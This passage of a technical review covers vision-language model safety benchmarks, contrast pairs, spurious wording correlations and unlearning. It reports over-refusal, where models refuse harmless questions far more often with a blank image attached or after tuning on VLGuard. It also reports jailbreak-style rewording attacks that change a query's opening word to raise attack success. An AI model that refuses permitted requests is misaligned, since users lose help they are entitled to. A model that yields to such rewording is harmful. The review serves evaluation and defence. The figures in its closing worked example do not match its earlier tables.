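2. GPT-4o rewrote each query to hide the danger. It then discarded queries that still revealed it and queries that had lost their original meaning.
3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the described pictures. Qwen2-VL-72B compared each picture with its description and revised the drawing instructions until the two matched.
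4. GPT-4o removed items whose picture and text did not fit together or were harmless in combination, and the researchers reviewed the rest.

This produced 2,241 different queries and 1,957 different pictures. Some of the pictures show alarming things, such as weapons or drugs, so a model could score well by refusing or warning whenever such an object appears, whatever the user asks. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees*, a 2025 benchmark paper, sets a stricter rule for its hand-designed unsafe items, requiring that the picture and the text each be harmless alone and become unsafe only together. The benchmark also has a separate subset for measuring oversensitivity.

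### Tuning with and without pictures

Hu and colleagues then used both kinds of test to compare models tuned with pictures and models tuned on text alone. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Model | Tuning | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | none | 50.6 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| | SFT, pictures and text | 99.2 | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| | SFT, text only | 96.4 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
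| | DPO, pictures and text | 96.6 | 99.9 | 27.0 |
| | DPO, text only | 90.6 | 98.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none | 87.2 | 77.5 | 13.8 |
| | SFT, pictures and text | 100 | 99.2 | 78.4 |
| | SFT, text only | 98.8 | 99.9 | 67.4 |

On the two leaky benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning on text alone did about as well as fine-tuning with pictures. On the jailbreak half of JailBreakV, LLaVA did much better when tuned on text alone than when tuned with pictures (93.2% against 66.1%). On VLSBench, every model tuned with pictures beat its text-only counterpart by 7 to 13 points.

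The two DPO runs make the fairest comparison because both used preference data from SPA-VL, and Hu and colleagues just removed the images for the text-only run. The supervised runs differ in more than images, since one used VLGuard and the other used 3,000 text queries from a different dataset, with refusals written by Llama 3. The 13-point difference between the DPO models on VLSBench is therefore the best evidence here that including images in the tuning data helps when the text doesn't reveal the danger.

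For Qwen2-VL, however, text-only tuning raised the VLSBench score by almost 54 points, about five sixths of the gain from tuning with pictures. The model may have learned from text to look for danger and applied this to pictures too, or it may have begun to warn users about almost everything. VLSBench can't distinguish between these explanations because its makers removed all the harmless items, and most of the tuned model's safe responses were warnings.

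The scoring rules also differ. Llama Guard 3 judged whether responses to SafeBench and VLSafe were harmful, while GPT-4o judged whether responses to VLSBench contained a refusal or a warning. When Wu and colleagues later scored the untuned Qwen2-VL-7B on VLSBench by harmlessness alone, it got 80.1% instead of 13.8%. Most of its failures under the stricter rule were apparently answers that overlooked the danger but were not themselves harmful. Scores within a column are comparable, but a drop from the SafeBench column to the VLSBench column is partly due to the change of rule.

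### Testing a benchmark without its pictures

Anyone with a benchmark and a model can test for leakage by running the same items with the picture, without it, and with a written description in its place. If the model refuses about as many harmful items without the picture, the benchmark doesn't show whether the model uses pictures. If it refuses many more with a description than with the picture, it can recognise the danger in words but fails to see it in the picture or to take it into account. Harmless items need the same test, because a model may refuse more of everything in one condition.

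The results can be harder to interpret than this suggests. Hu and colleagues ran the check on 200 VLSBench items:

| Model | Picture | No picture | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16.0% safe | 29.5% safe | 22.5% safe |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 17.0% safe | 12.5% safe | 11.5% safe |

Qwen2-VL did best with no picture. Its refusals rose from 1.0% to 19.5%, while its warnings fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. The queries refer to things the model could no longer see, so many of these refusals may have been statements that a picture was missing. A tester has to read some of the responses to find out. In this table, only Qwen2-VL was safer with descriptions than with pictures, although Hu and colleagues conclude that this is true of models generally.

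Image descriptions can also help locate a failure. In *Multimodal Situational Safety*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to judge whether a user's plan was safe in the situation shown. They added either a correct description written by hand or one the model had written. Correct descriptions helped both open and commercial models, especially the open ones. In ordinary chat situations, the open models also improved with their own descriptions. They sometimes named the hazard when asked to describe the picture but overlooked it when asked only for a judgement. For household robot tasks, the models' own descriptions made the judgements worse because the descriptions contained too many irrelevant details.

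### Contrast pairs as a test

In a contrast pair, the tester keeps the query the same and changes the picture so that the right response also changes. The tester then doesn't have to guess whether the text alone was enough to determine the right response. For example, a question about how to practise running "here" is harmless if the picture shows a clear path, but calls for a warning if it shows the edge of a cliff.

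Suppose that a model uses only the text. For each pair, it either answers both items or refuses both, so it is right once and wrong once, and its accuracy is exactly 50%. If r_u is the share of unsafe pictures that bring a refusal or warning, and r_s the share of safe pictures that do, the accuracy over both kinds is

(r_u + (1 − r_s)) / 2 = 50% + (r_u − r_s) / 2

The gap r_u − r_s therefore measures how much the images change the model's behaviour in the right direction. A model can't widen the gap by becoming more cautious about everything, since that raises both terms.

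Zhou and colleagues used this design for MSSBench, which has 1,200 chat items and 760 household robot items, though later papers count 1,820 in all. For the chat items, they took photographs from COCO, a standard image dataset, and had GPT-4o name an activity that would be safe in each one and a situation where the same activity would be dangerous. GPT-4o also filtered out implausible combinations. The researchers then searched the web for pictures of the dangerous situations, and three of them checked the results before GPT-4o wrote the final queries. In the test prompt, they told the model that the picture was its own first-person view and that the user was there with it.

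In the chat items, LLaVA-1.6 refused or warned in 1.7% of unsafe situations and 0.9% of safe ones, a gap of 0.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest gap of the eight models, 38.3 points, but missed more than half of the unsafe situations. Telling the models to judge safety explicitly made them notice more dangers, but also made them oversensitive in safe situations.

In the MSSBench chat pairs, all the safe photographs come from COCO and all the unsafe ones come from a web search. This weakness matters more for training than for testing, because a model trained on pairs like these could learn to tell the two sources apart, as in the earlier example of memes and holiday photographs.

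For 1,800 of the 3,600 items in *VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o proposed a query with one safe and one unsafe object, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms, and the researchers paired photographs of the two from the same search engine. In three rounds of review, they replaced unsuitable pictures and rewrote queries that named the danger. The other 1,800 items vary the text instead, presenting XSTest's 450 questions in four formats that move part of the question into a picture.

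Geng and colleagues count both needless refusals and needless warnings as errors. The table gives averages for the items with varied pictures.

| Model | Refused or warned, unsafe picture | Refused or warned, safe picture | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 10.8% | 55.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 57.6% | 21.2% | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 30.5% | 8.4% | 22.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 31.3% | 5.0% | 26.3 |
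| VLGuard-tuned LLaVA, 7B | 62.4% | 46.0% | 16.4 |
| VLGuard-tuned LLaVA, 13B | 69.3% | 48.2% | 21.1 |
| SPA-VL-tuned LLaVA, DPO | 58.0% | 34.6% | 23.4 |

The safety-tuned models refused or warned about twice as often as the ordinary LLaVA models when the picture was unsafe, but four to ten times as often when it was safe. The gap between their rates for unsafe and safe pictures was no wider overall. The VLGuard models were tuned from LLaVA-v1.5 and the untuned models here are v1.6, so the table doesn't compare the same model before and after tuning. But the results fit what Ding and colleagues found on MSSBench, where short refusals made models much more cautious but only partly better at recognising danger.

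The averages also hide large differences between subjects. On discrimination, the 7B model tuned on VLGuard refused or warned for 80.2% of the unsafe pictures and 75.6% of the safe ones, so whether the picture was safe made little difference. On illegal activities, the model was too permissive and refused or warned for only 36.7% of the unsafe pictures.

### Contrast pairs as training data

Contrast pairs can expose models that ignore the picture, and training on such pairs may teach models to use it. *SafetyPairs*, a 2025 study, tried this on guard models with more than 1,500 hand-checked pairs. The two pictures in each pair differ only in features that matter to a given safety policy. Adding the pairs to the training data helped small guard models learn from few examples. However, a guard model only has to label a picture, while an assistant also has to combine the picture with a request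 and write a suitable answer.

ContraSafe-VL, by Wu and colleagues, is a training set for assistants. It has 53,101 items in 12 risk categories, and every item comes with a chosen and a rejected response. Of these items, 20,230 form 10,115 contrast pairs. The two items in a pair have exactly the same text but different pictures and opposite safety labels.

Wu and colleagues used only open models because commercial ones may refuse to write or edit unsafe material. They gave Qwen3-VL-235B sample pictures and human-written queries, and it wrote new queries. It kept an unsafe query only if the text seemed safe alone but unsafe with the picture. It also wrote safe queries about pictures that an edit could make unsafe. For each picture-query pair, it then described an edit to the picture that should reverse the safety label, and Qwen-Image-Edit made the edit. Qwen3-VL-235B then checked that the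 edited picture followed the instruction, had no obvious flaws and still fitted the query.

Some edits turn an unsafe item into a safe one by changing the picture, and others do the reverse. If every edit made the picture safe, a model could fit every training pair by answering when it detected traces of editing and refusing otherwise, without learning anything about danger.

Editing in both directions fully protects against this only if the two directions are about equally common. If 70% of the edits made pictures safe, a model that treated every edited picture as safe would classify 70% of the pictures correctly. The balance also has to hold within each risk category. Even then, the two directions may leave different traces, because making a picture safe often means removing or replacing an object, while making it unsafe often means adding one.

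Three judge models labelled each item before and after editing, and the final label was set by majority vote. Wu and colleagues kept a pair only if one version was labelled safe and the other unsafe. If each judge mislabelled 10% of items, independently of the others, the majority would mislabel 2.8%. Judges trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement over a single judge is probably smaller.

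Fixed text prevents a text shortcut, but not the picture shortcut described for VLSBench. A model could still sort many of the pairs by whether the picture contains a weapon, without considering the request. To prevent this, the training set also needs the same picture with different requests, as VLGuard has for its safe images. ContraSafe-VL partly does this, since many of its 32,871 unpaired items combine the original and edited pictures with other queries.

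### A loss that compares two pictures

Ordinary DPO compares two responses to one picture and query. Wu and colleagues add a loss, which they call CoPO, that compares two pictures while the query and the response stay the same:

L_CoPO(θ) = −log σ( β · [ r_θ(y; x, q) − r_θ(y; x′, q) ] )

x is the picture for which y is the chosen response, and x′ is the other picture in the pair. As usual in DPO, r_θ(y; x, q) stands for log(π_θ(y | x, q) / π_ref(y | x, q)), which measures how much more likely training has made the response. The full objective is L_DPO + L_CoPO, with a small supervised term added.

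If x is the unsafe picture, y is typically a refusal or a warning, and if x is the safe picture, y is a helpful answer. In both cases, the loss falls when y becomes more likely with x than with the other picture, relative to the starting model.

This loss does not reward general caution. If training doubles the probability of a warning for both pictures, both values of r_θ are log 2, their difference is zero, and the loss stays at its starting value of log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability only for the unsafe picture, and β is 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.659. The DPO loss on the unsafe item, however, would fall in both cases, provided the rejected response became no more likely.

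As with DPO, the loss can also fall when the response becomes less likely with both images, as long as its probability drops more with the wrong image. The DPO term and the supervised term therefore have to keep good responses likely.

### Does the picture carry the signal?

Wu and colleagues had a VLM judge rate the safety of queries from 1 to 5, first from the text alone and then with the picture. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as unsafe.

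| Items | Text only | With picture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 2.788 | 2.952 | +0.164 |
| BeaverTails-V | 1.964 | 2.170 | +0.206 |
| ContraSafe-VL pairs, safe picture | 3.840 | 4.256 | +0.416 |
| ContraSafe-VL pairs, unsafe picture | 3.840 | 2.510 | −1.330 |

For the same text, items with unsafe pictures scored 1.746 points lower on average than items with safe ones. Wu and colleagues kept only pairs that their judges labelled differently, so some difference was inevitable and its size is more informative than its existence. The text-only rating was 3.840, which shows that most of the queries sound fairly harmless by themselves.

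The small changes for SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V are harder to interpret. Each is an average over a whole dataset, so pictures that made queries seem safer may have offset pictures that made them seem more dangerous. The average absolute change per item would show how much the pictures matter in those datasets. None of these ratings shows whether a model trained on the data uses the pictures.

Wu and colleagues come closer to answering that with ablations on Qwen2-VL-7B, in which they removed or replaced parts of the method. One version used ordinary DPO, without the contrast pairs or the CoPO loss. Two others kept the loss but replaced the second picture in each comparison with a random crop of the first, covering 20% of it in one version and 50% in the other. The full method balanced safety and over-refusal better than all three, most clearly at high levels of safety.

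The first version changes both the data and the loss, so its result doesn't show which helped. Training on the same pairs with DPO alone would separate the two effects. The cropped versions are more informative, because they also compare two pictures but perform worse than the full method. However, a crop of an unsafe picture may still contain the danger. The loss would then make a warning less likely for a picture that needs one, so the crops themselves may have hurt training. The results also come from only one, older model.

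Tuning with ContraSafe-VL gave the highest average safety score on all three models that Wu and colleagues tested, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs either, because they used the CoPO loss only with their own data. Adding more ContraSafe-VL data increased over-refusal only up to a point. Over-refusal rose from 4.1% to 8.9% as the preference data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 items. With the full set, it fell to 6.3% while the safety score rose by another point.

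### One editor, one style

A single model, Qwen-Image-Edit, made all the edited pictures. It may draw dangerous objects with similar lighting, in similar positions or with sharp outlines. A model tuned on these pictures could learn to recognise a weapon that Qwen-Image-Edit has added and still overlook one in an ordinary photograph. Editing in both directions doesn't solve this, because the added weapons would still all come from the same editor.

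A developer can test for it by measuring the gap r_u − r_s on pairs from the same editor, pairs from another editor, and pairs of real photographs, such as those in VSCBench. If tuning widens the gap by 40 points on pairs from the same editor but by only 10 on photographs, the model has learned something specific to that editor. The developer can also have the editor make harmless changes to both safe and unsafe pictures, such as a different wall colour, and check that the model's answers stay the same.

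### Refusals that depend on irrelevant pictures

Even released commercial models can react to a picture that has nothing to do with the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models the same text with and without a blank white picture. Every prompt in a condition had the same picture file, so the file carried no information about the particular request. The prompts were 100 neutral instructions and 100 harmless questions that sound risky. The table shows the percentage refused, first without the blank picture and then with it.

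| Model | Neutral instructions | Harmless but risky-sounding questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 |

The risky-sounding questions in this run concerned only deception and harassment, because the researchers had taken the first 100 from a file sorted by category. They repeated the test on three of the models with 300 questions from all ten categories. The effect appeared across topics and was larger than in the first run.

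Zhang and colleagues found that some models' refusal rates depended on which uninformative picture accompanied the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black picture than with a white one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 28 points higher with a picture of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape than with a blank picture of the same size. GPT-4o mini showed almost no such difference. If people attach pictures more often in sensitive situations, some extra caution would be reasonable when a picture is present, but that wouldn't explain why the choice of uninformative picture mattered. Telling the models to ignore the picture removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in refusals in the three affected models.

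The effect also appears outside commercial services, which may add their own filters. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B themselves, and in three separate runs, adding a blank picture raised its refusal rate on risky-sounding questions by 28 to 32 percentage points. A large blank picture (1,536 pixels square) produced a refusal rate 16 points higher than a small one (256 pixels square). An equivalent amount of filler text didn't raise refusals above the plain-text rate, so input length doesn't explain the effect. Three other open models showed no significant change on harmless questions, but one of them, Pixtral-12B, became less safe on harmful requests, with its attack success rate rising from 48% to 81%.

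These results affect the no-picture check described earlier, because removing a picture removes both its content and the presence of an attachment. Suppose that a model refuses 40% of a set of harmful queries without a picture, 65% with a blank picture and 80% with the intended one. The no-picture check would show a difference of 40 percentage points, but only 15 of those would come from the picture's content. The tester therefore needs a third condition with an irrelevant picture of the same size, and preferably several such pictures, since their colour and content can also affect the result.

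Contrast pairs avoid most of this problem, because both items have a picture attached. They work best when the two pictures also match in size, brightness and amount of detail, which is easier to achieve with edited pairs than with pairs assembled from separate photographs.

Training on contrast pairs may still leave the problem in place, or even add to it. In every ContraSafe-VL pair, the two pictures call for different responses, and the CoPO loss rewards the model for responding differently. The pairs don't teach it which changes to ignore. A tuning set could also include pairs in which the wall colour, the picture size or an irrelevant object changes but the target response stays the same.

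Zhang and colleagues tested released models, not models tuned on contrast pairs, so the effect of such tuning is still unknown. Ding and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern about safety tuning in general, because the Qwen2-VL model tuned on short refusals refused safe instructions far more often with a blank picture than with none. A developer can measure the effect directly by asking the model the same harmless questions before and after tuning, each with no picture, a white picture, a black picture and an unrelated photograph. If tuning widens both the differences between these conditions and the gap on contrast pairs, the model has become more sensitive to pictures in general as well as to danger.

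## Testing whether the model learned the wording instead of the harm

A rewording test, unlike a contrast pair, changes some of the words in a request but keeps its meaning and the picture the same, so the right response doesn't change. If a model refuses one version and answers the other, it is reacting to words that have nothing to do with harm. This usually comes from a spurious correlation in the tuning data, a link between the right response and a feature unrelated to harm.

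### Opening words in VLGuard

Chen and colleagues counted the opening words of VLGuard's training queries. More than 80% of the safe queries begin with "what". Unsafe queries often begin with "can", which also occurs in safe queries, or "share", which occurs only in unsafe ones.

Beginning a query with "what" or "share" doesn't make it harmful or safe. A user who asks what kind of drink a picture shows wants the same answer as one who tells the model to share the kind of drink. But during training on VLGuard, a model could have refused every query beginning with "share" without ever being wrong, and it would usually have been right to answer every query beginning with "what".

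A model that has learned to judge queries by their opening words may answer a new harmful query because it begins with "what", or refuse a new harmless one because it begins with "share". Such refusals affect even people who have never tried to get around a model's safety training.

### Results after changing the opening word

Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B before and after tuning on VLGuard. They changed VLGuard's harmful test queries to begin with "what" and its harmless ones to begin with "share". Their main results for the harmful queries use three attempts, each with a different paraphrase, and count an attack as successful if the model answered any of the three. They report one-attempt results in a separate analysis. The table shows percentages.

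| Model | Attack success, original wording | Reworded, one attempt | Reworded, three attempts | Harmless queries refused, original wording | Reworded, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 64.25 | 74.43 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VLGuard, mixed tuning | 0.23 | 24.66 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc tuning | 0.23 | 25.34 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 |

The results are clearest for the 558 harmless queries. After mixed tuning, the model refused 25 of them in their original wording and 512 after rewording. The untuned model refused two in both versions, so the rewording alone didn't make the queries look dangerous. The tuning taught the model to refuse the reworded queries, which VLGuard's in-distribution test could not have revealed.

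The rise in attack success from 0.23% to 54.98% looks just as dramatic, but it combines the change of wording with the extra attempts. With one attempt, the rate was 24.66%. (The text of the paper gives 29% for what appears to be the same test.) Three independent attempts at 24.66% would give

1 − (1 − 0.2466)³ ≈ 57%

The observed 54.98% is close to this, so more than half of the rise comes from trying three times. But the extra attempts only helped once the opening word had changed. When Chen and colleagues paraphrased the harmful queries without adding "what", the attack success rate stayed low however many paraphrases they tried.

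Attempts are often far from independent. After post-hoc tuning, the same calculation predicts 58%, but the observed rate was 46.83%. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Qwen3-VL-8B had attack success rates of 29.2%, 31.4% and 29.0% on three separate attempts at an attack benchmark called MML-WR. Independence would give about 66% over all three, but the combined rate was only 38.6%, because mostly the same items succeeded each time. Those attempts repeated each item unchanged, while Chen and colleagues paraphrased theirs, which may be why theirs behaved more independently. (The table in *Seeing Through Conflicts* needs some caution. On another benchmark it gives a combined rate of 24.4%, below one of the three single rates, which is impossible.)

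The untuned model's attack success rate also rose, from 64.25% to 74.43% with one attempt, so some of the reworded queries were easier to get an answer to. Tuning lowered attack success by 64 points on the original queries and by 50 points on the reworded ones. On this comparison, more than three quarters of the gain survived the change of wording, although the paper's title, *Safety Mirage*, suggests that the safety was an illusion. The tuned model's near-zero score was still misleading, because it understated how often the model would answer harmful queries.

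### What the judge counted as unsafe

The attack success figures also depend on an unusual scoring rule. Chen and colleagues first counted refusals, then used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether each remaining response was relevant to the query and the picture. They counted every relevant response as unsafe. The judging instructions cover detail, clarity and correctness, but not harm.

Counting relevant answers as successful attacks is a serious weakness for these items. The tuned model's figures are consistent with a test on the 442 items in VLGuard's Unsafe subset, where the picture itself is harmful. A neutral explanation of what a hateful meme is about would be relevant, so it would count as a successful attack. Turning an instruction into a question that begins with "what" could easily make such explanations more common. The share of reworded queries that got a truly harmful answer may therefore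 be well below 24.66%, and the only way to find out is to check the responses for harm.

Even so, the result shows that the model relied on wording, because a model that had learned from VLGuard to refuse all harmful pictures would have refused these items regardless of the opening word. The results on harmless queries count only refusals, so they don't depend on the relevance judge.

### Evidence that the opening word is the cause

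Rewording a query can also make it shorter, clearer or less direct, so Chen and colleagues ran a masking test as well. They replaced one word of the query with a blank placeholder and measured how the probability of a refusal changed. The tuned model became much more likely to refuse harmful queries when they masked "what", and less likely to refuse harmless ones when they masked "share". The rest of each query stayed the same, so this test is stronger evidence than the rewording test that the opening word affects refusals. A general reaction to the placeholder, which is itself an unusual input, would not raise refusals in one case and lower them in the other.

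Chen and colleagues found further evidence in a model trained on a different dataset, SPA-VL. The SPA-VL team had tuned this version of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on their preference data with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. SPA-VL's queries often begin with "what", and many of them are harmful. Changing the opening of its harmless queries to "what" had the opposite effect on this model, raising refusals from about 39% to 79% with one attempt. Giving harmful queries a different opening that is rare in SPA-VL raised the attack success rate from about 12% to nearly 30%.

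The same word therefore made one LLaVA model more likely to answer and another more likely to refuse, depending on the tuning data. If "what" simply made queries sound more innocent, both models should have become more likely to answer. The SPA-VL result also shows that preference training doesn't prevent this kind of shortcut, even though it doesn't train the model on a fixed refusal for each harmful query.

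Adding noise, blurring the pictures or shifting their colours made almost no difference. The mixed-tuned model's three-attempt rate stayed between 54% and 55%, and it still refused about 91% of the reworded harmless queries. The shortcut also affected tests from outside VLGuard. Over three attempts, the model's attack success rate rose from 0.60% to 48.81% on MM-SafetyBench and from zero to 20% on FigStep. Judging by the percentages, Chen and colleagues probably used small versions of these benchmarks, with 168 and 50 items respectively, so the FigStep figure is about ten successes.

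The researchers also tried an attack that adds meaningless text found by automated search. Over three attempts, it raised the mixed-tuned model's attack success rate on VLGuard to only 5.54%. A common word from the model's own training data was much more effective. But the researchers had optimised the meaningless text on a single picture and query, so a more thorough search might have worked better.

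### Unlearning as a remedy

Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of refusals as training targets, which lets the model associate the opening words with refusing. They propose machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular data or knowledge. It needs examples of harmful material, but no target refusals. They tried two unlearning methods, both originally developed for language models.

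Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. It minimises

L_RMU(θ) = E[ ‖M_θ(x) − c · v‖² ]

where x is a harmful item, M_θ(x) is the model's internal state at an intermediate layer, v is a random vector, and c sets its size. The loss falls as the internal states for harmful items move towards the random vector, which carries no information about the request. Each harmful item in this experiment consisted of a VLGuard query and the most harmful response that the original LLaVA models had given to it.

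Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works like DPO with only a rejected example:

L_NPO(θ) = E[ −(2/β) · log σ( −β · log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)) ) ]

The loss falls when the model gives harmful text a lower probability than the starting model did. With β = 0.6, as in the experiment, the loss starts at about 2.31 and falls to 1.69 when the probability halves. As the probability approaches zero, so does the loss, and training changes the model less and less. A simpler method that maximises the error on harmful text has no such limit and can damage the whole model.

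Both methods also need a loss that protects ordinary abilities. Chen and colleagues combined normal fine-tuning on harmless items with a term that keeps the model's behaviour on them close to the original. Without the normal fine-tuning, training was often unstable or the model collapsed.

By their measures, unlearning worked well. RMU lowered attack success on VLGuard to 1.29%, and it rose only to 5.06% after rewording with one attempt and to 10.18% with three. Refusals of reworded harmless queries reached 7.56%, compared with 91.76% after mixed tuning. Accuracy on four general image benchmarks fell by between 0.1 and 1.8 points from the untuned model's level. The breakdown of responses to harmful queries in their original wording is less encouraging:

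| Model | Relevant, counted as unsafe | Irrelevant | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 64.25% | 30.09% | 5.66% |
| Mixed tuning | 0.23% | 0% | 99.77% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 46.42% | 51.09% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 93.96% | 4.75% |

After RMU, 93.96% of the responses to harmful queries were irrelevant, a category that includes vague and nonsensical answers under the judge's instructions. The model refused slightly fewer of these queries than before. In MSTS's terms, the irrelevant responses are closer to "safe by accident" than "safe by design". They keep harmful information from the user, but someone who is about to do something dangerous gets no warning, and a user with a legitimate reason for asking isn't told that the model has declined.

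The low refusal rate on reworded harmless queries is also weaker evidence than it seems. The RMU model usually responds to harmful queries with irrelevant text, so it might do the same when it mistakes a harmless query for a harmful one. Chen and colleagues counted only refusals on harmless queries, so this mistake would not appear in their results. The material to be unlearned still contains all the queries that begin with "share", and the harmless material contains none from VLGuard. A model could therefore learn to link "share" with irrelevant text instead of refusal. The general image benchmarks would probably not reveal this either, unless their questions also began with "share".

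Research on text-only models gives some reason for this concern. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) found that language models that have undergone unlearning misbehave when a word from the unlearned material appears in a harmless query. It compares the word to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden response trained into a model, and argues that current methods suppress and redirect knowledge without erasing it. *SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for six scientific fields, tested the unlearning method RMU on language models' biology and chemistry knowledge. The models gave somewhat fewer harmful answers, mainly because they had become worse at biology, and the improvement didn't extend to other fields.

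A fair test of unlearning would sort the responses to harmless queries into helpful, irrelevant and refused, before and after rewording the queries. *SafeEraser*, a benchmark of 3,000 images and 28,800 question-answer pairs by Chen, Deng and colleagues, measures how well a multimodal model has forgotten unsafe material and how useful the model remains.

Unlearning can also target the spurious correlation. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with models that report an object because it often appears against the background shown. One of its methods unlearns the "yes" answer for pictures that have the typical background but not the object, and preserves correct answers for pictures that have the object without the background. It reduced these errors in most tests on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The equivalent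 for VLGuard would be to unlearn refusals of harmless queries that begin with "share", but a developer who has collected those queries can more simply add them to the tuning set with helpful answers.

### Evidence from newer models

Chen and colleagues tested only LLaVA-v1.5 (7B and 13B), mostly with one training set. The 13B version did no better. After mixed tuning, its attack success rate over three attempts was 57.01%, and it refused 92.63% of the reworded harmless queries. They acknowledge that models larger than 13B may behave differently. Newer models of the same size may also behave differently, since most already have some safety training. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) treats spurious correlations as an established weakness of supervised safety tuning, but its source is the same LLaVA experiment.

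The nearest evidence on a newer model is about its internal states. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 198 MOSSBench photographs with one harmless and one harmful request. They replaced every photograph with a plain grey picture and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B to tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.9645. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On the 133 pairs with none of 80 listed hazard words, it reached 0.9760.

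Something in the wording other than obvious hazard words therefore separates these requests almost perfectly. Part of it may be a difference in intent, because the two requests in a pair are for different things. The probe shows only that the information is available inside the model, not whether a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL would use it to decide when to refuse. Testing that directly would require tuning Qwen3-VL on VLGuard and running the rewording test before and after.

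The same study found that a linear classifier using only coarse colour statistics could separate VLGuard's safe pictures from its unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.989. A model could learn this shortcut too, and rewording the queries wouldn't expose it.

More recent evidence from text-only models also suggests that harmless wording can become a signal for refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed only the explicitly harmful words from harmful training queries and called what remained refusal triggers. Harmless queries that the models refused had internal states closer to those of the triggers than harmless queries they answered. The problem in VLGuard may therefore extend beyond opening words to whole sentence patterns, which are harder to find by counting.

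### Checking a new tuning set

The simplest way for a developer to look for such patterns before training is to count how often each surface feature occurs with each kind of target response. Useful features include the query's opening word, its length, whether it is a question or an instruction, polite phrases, the language and the template. In VLGuard, 66% of the training items call for a refusal or warning. If a feature has nothing to do with harm, about 66% of the items that have it should call for one, but for "share" the figure is 100%.

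Rare words often have extreme percentages by chance. A harmless word that occurs in three queries would appear only in refused ones 29% of the time (0.66³), even if it had no connection with refusal. For a word that occurs in 30 queries, the chance is about four in a million. A developer should therefore start with features that are both common and one-sided. Someone then has to decide which of them are irrelevant, because some words, such as "crime", are one-sided for good reason.

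Counting single features misses combinations of features. To find these, the developer can train a small text classifier to predict the label from the first few words, or from the whole query with content words removed, and test it on held-out queries. Always predicting "refuse" would be right for 66% of VLGuard, but if the classifier is right for 90%, it has found a pattern in the wording that a VLM can probably learn too.

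The target responses need the same check when the data is for a guard model, which may later serve as the judge in an evaluation. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a training set for guard models, were labelled unharmful. Most refusals are harmless, so the labels may well be correct, but a guard model trained on them could learn to label any response that opens with a polite refusal as unharmful, even if harmful content follows. Another training set, Aegis2, includes 5,200 safe responses that explain the harm, offer other help or change the subject, so its safe responses don't all look like refusals.

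After finding a one-sided feature, the developer can rebalance the data so that the feature appears in the same share of harmful and harmless queries. Suppose 200 of VLGuard's 2,000 harmful items, or 10%, began with "share". The developer would rewrite about 102 of the 1,023 harmless queries to begin with "share" and keep their helpful answers. Likewise, more of the harmful queries should begin with "what". Rewriting existing queries instead of adding new ones keeps the ratio of harmful to harmless items unchanged. The developer should count again afterwards, since using a model to rewrite the queries may introduce new patterns.

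Rebalancing one feature may help with others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of spurious correlation from GPT-4o's wrong answers to questions about pictures. The best of 15 models got only 35.0% of the resulting questions right, though the questions were chosen to be hard. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples that break such correlations improved results on kinds of correlation that the training examples hadn't covered. It is unclear whether this also holds for refusals.

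The test set needs at least two new versions of each harmful and harmless item, one with the suspicious feature and one paraphrased without it, so that the tester can separate the effect of the feature from the effect of rewording. People should check that the meaning and the right response haven't changed. The test set should also include pairs of items in which changing a single word changes the right response. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) includes such pairs. For a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop, a question about where to stand is safe with the word "behind" and unsafe with "beyond". A model that ignored small changes in wording would pass the rewording test but fail on these pairs.

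The developer then runs all versions on the model before and after tuning, with the same number of attempts for each. The part of the change that comes from tuning is

(tuned, reworded − tuned, original) − (untuned, reworded − untuned, original)

With one attempt, rewording raises the mixed-tuned LLaVA model's attack success rate on harmful queries by about 14 points (from 10.18% to 24.43%) and its refusal rate on harmless ones by about 87 points (from 0% to 87.28%). An evaluation that reworded only the harmful queries would have missed the increase in refusals, which is the larger effect.

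Finally, the developer can tune the same backbone on the rebalanced set and repeat the comparison. If both differences shrink, the wording in the original set was at least part of the cause. The attack success rate on the original test queries may also rise, because the model can no longer use the opening word to recognise them. That rise would show how much of the earlier score depended on the shortcut.

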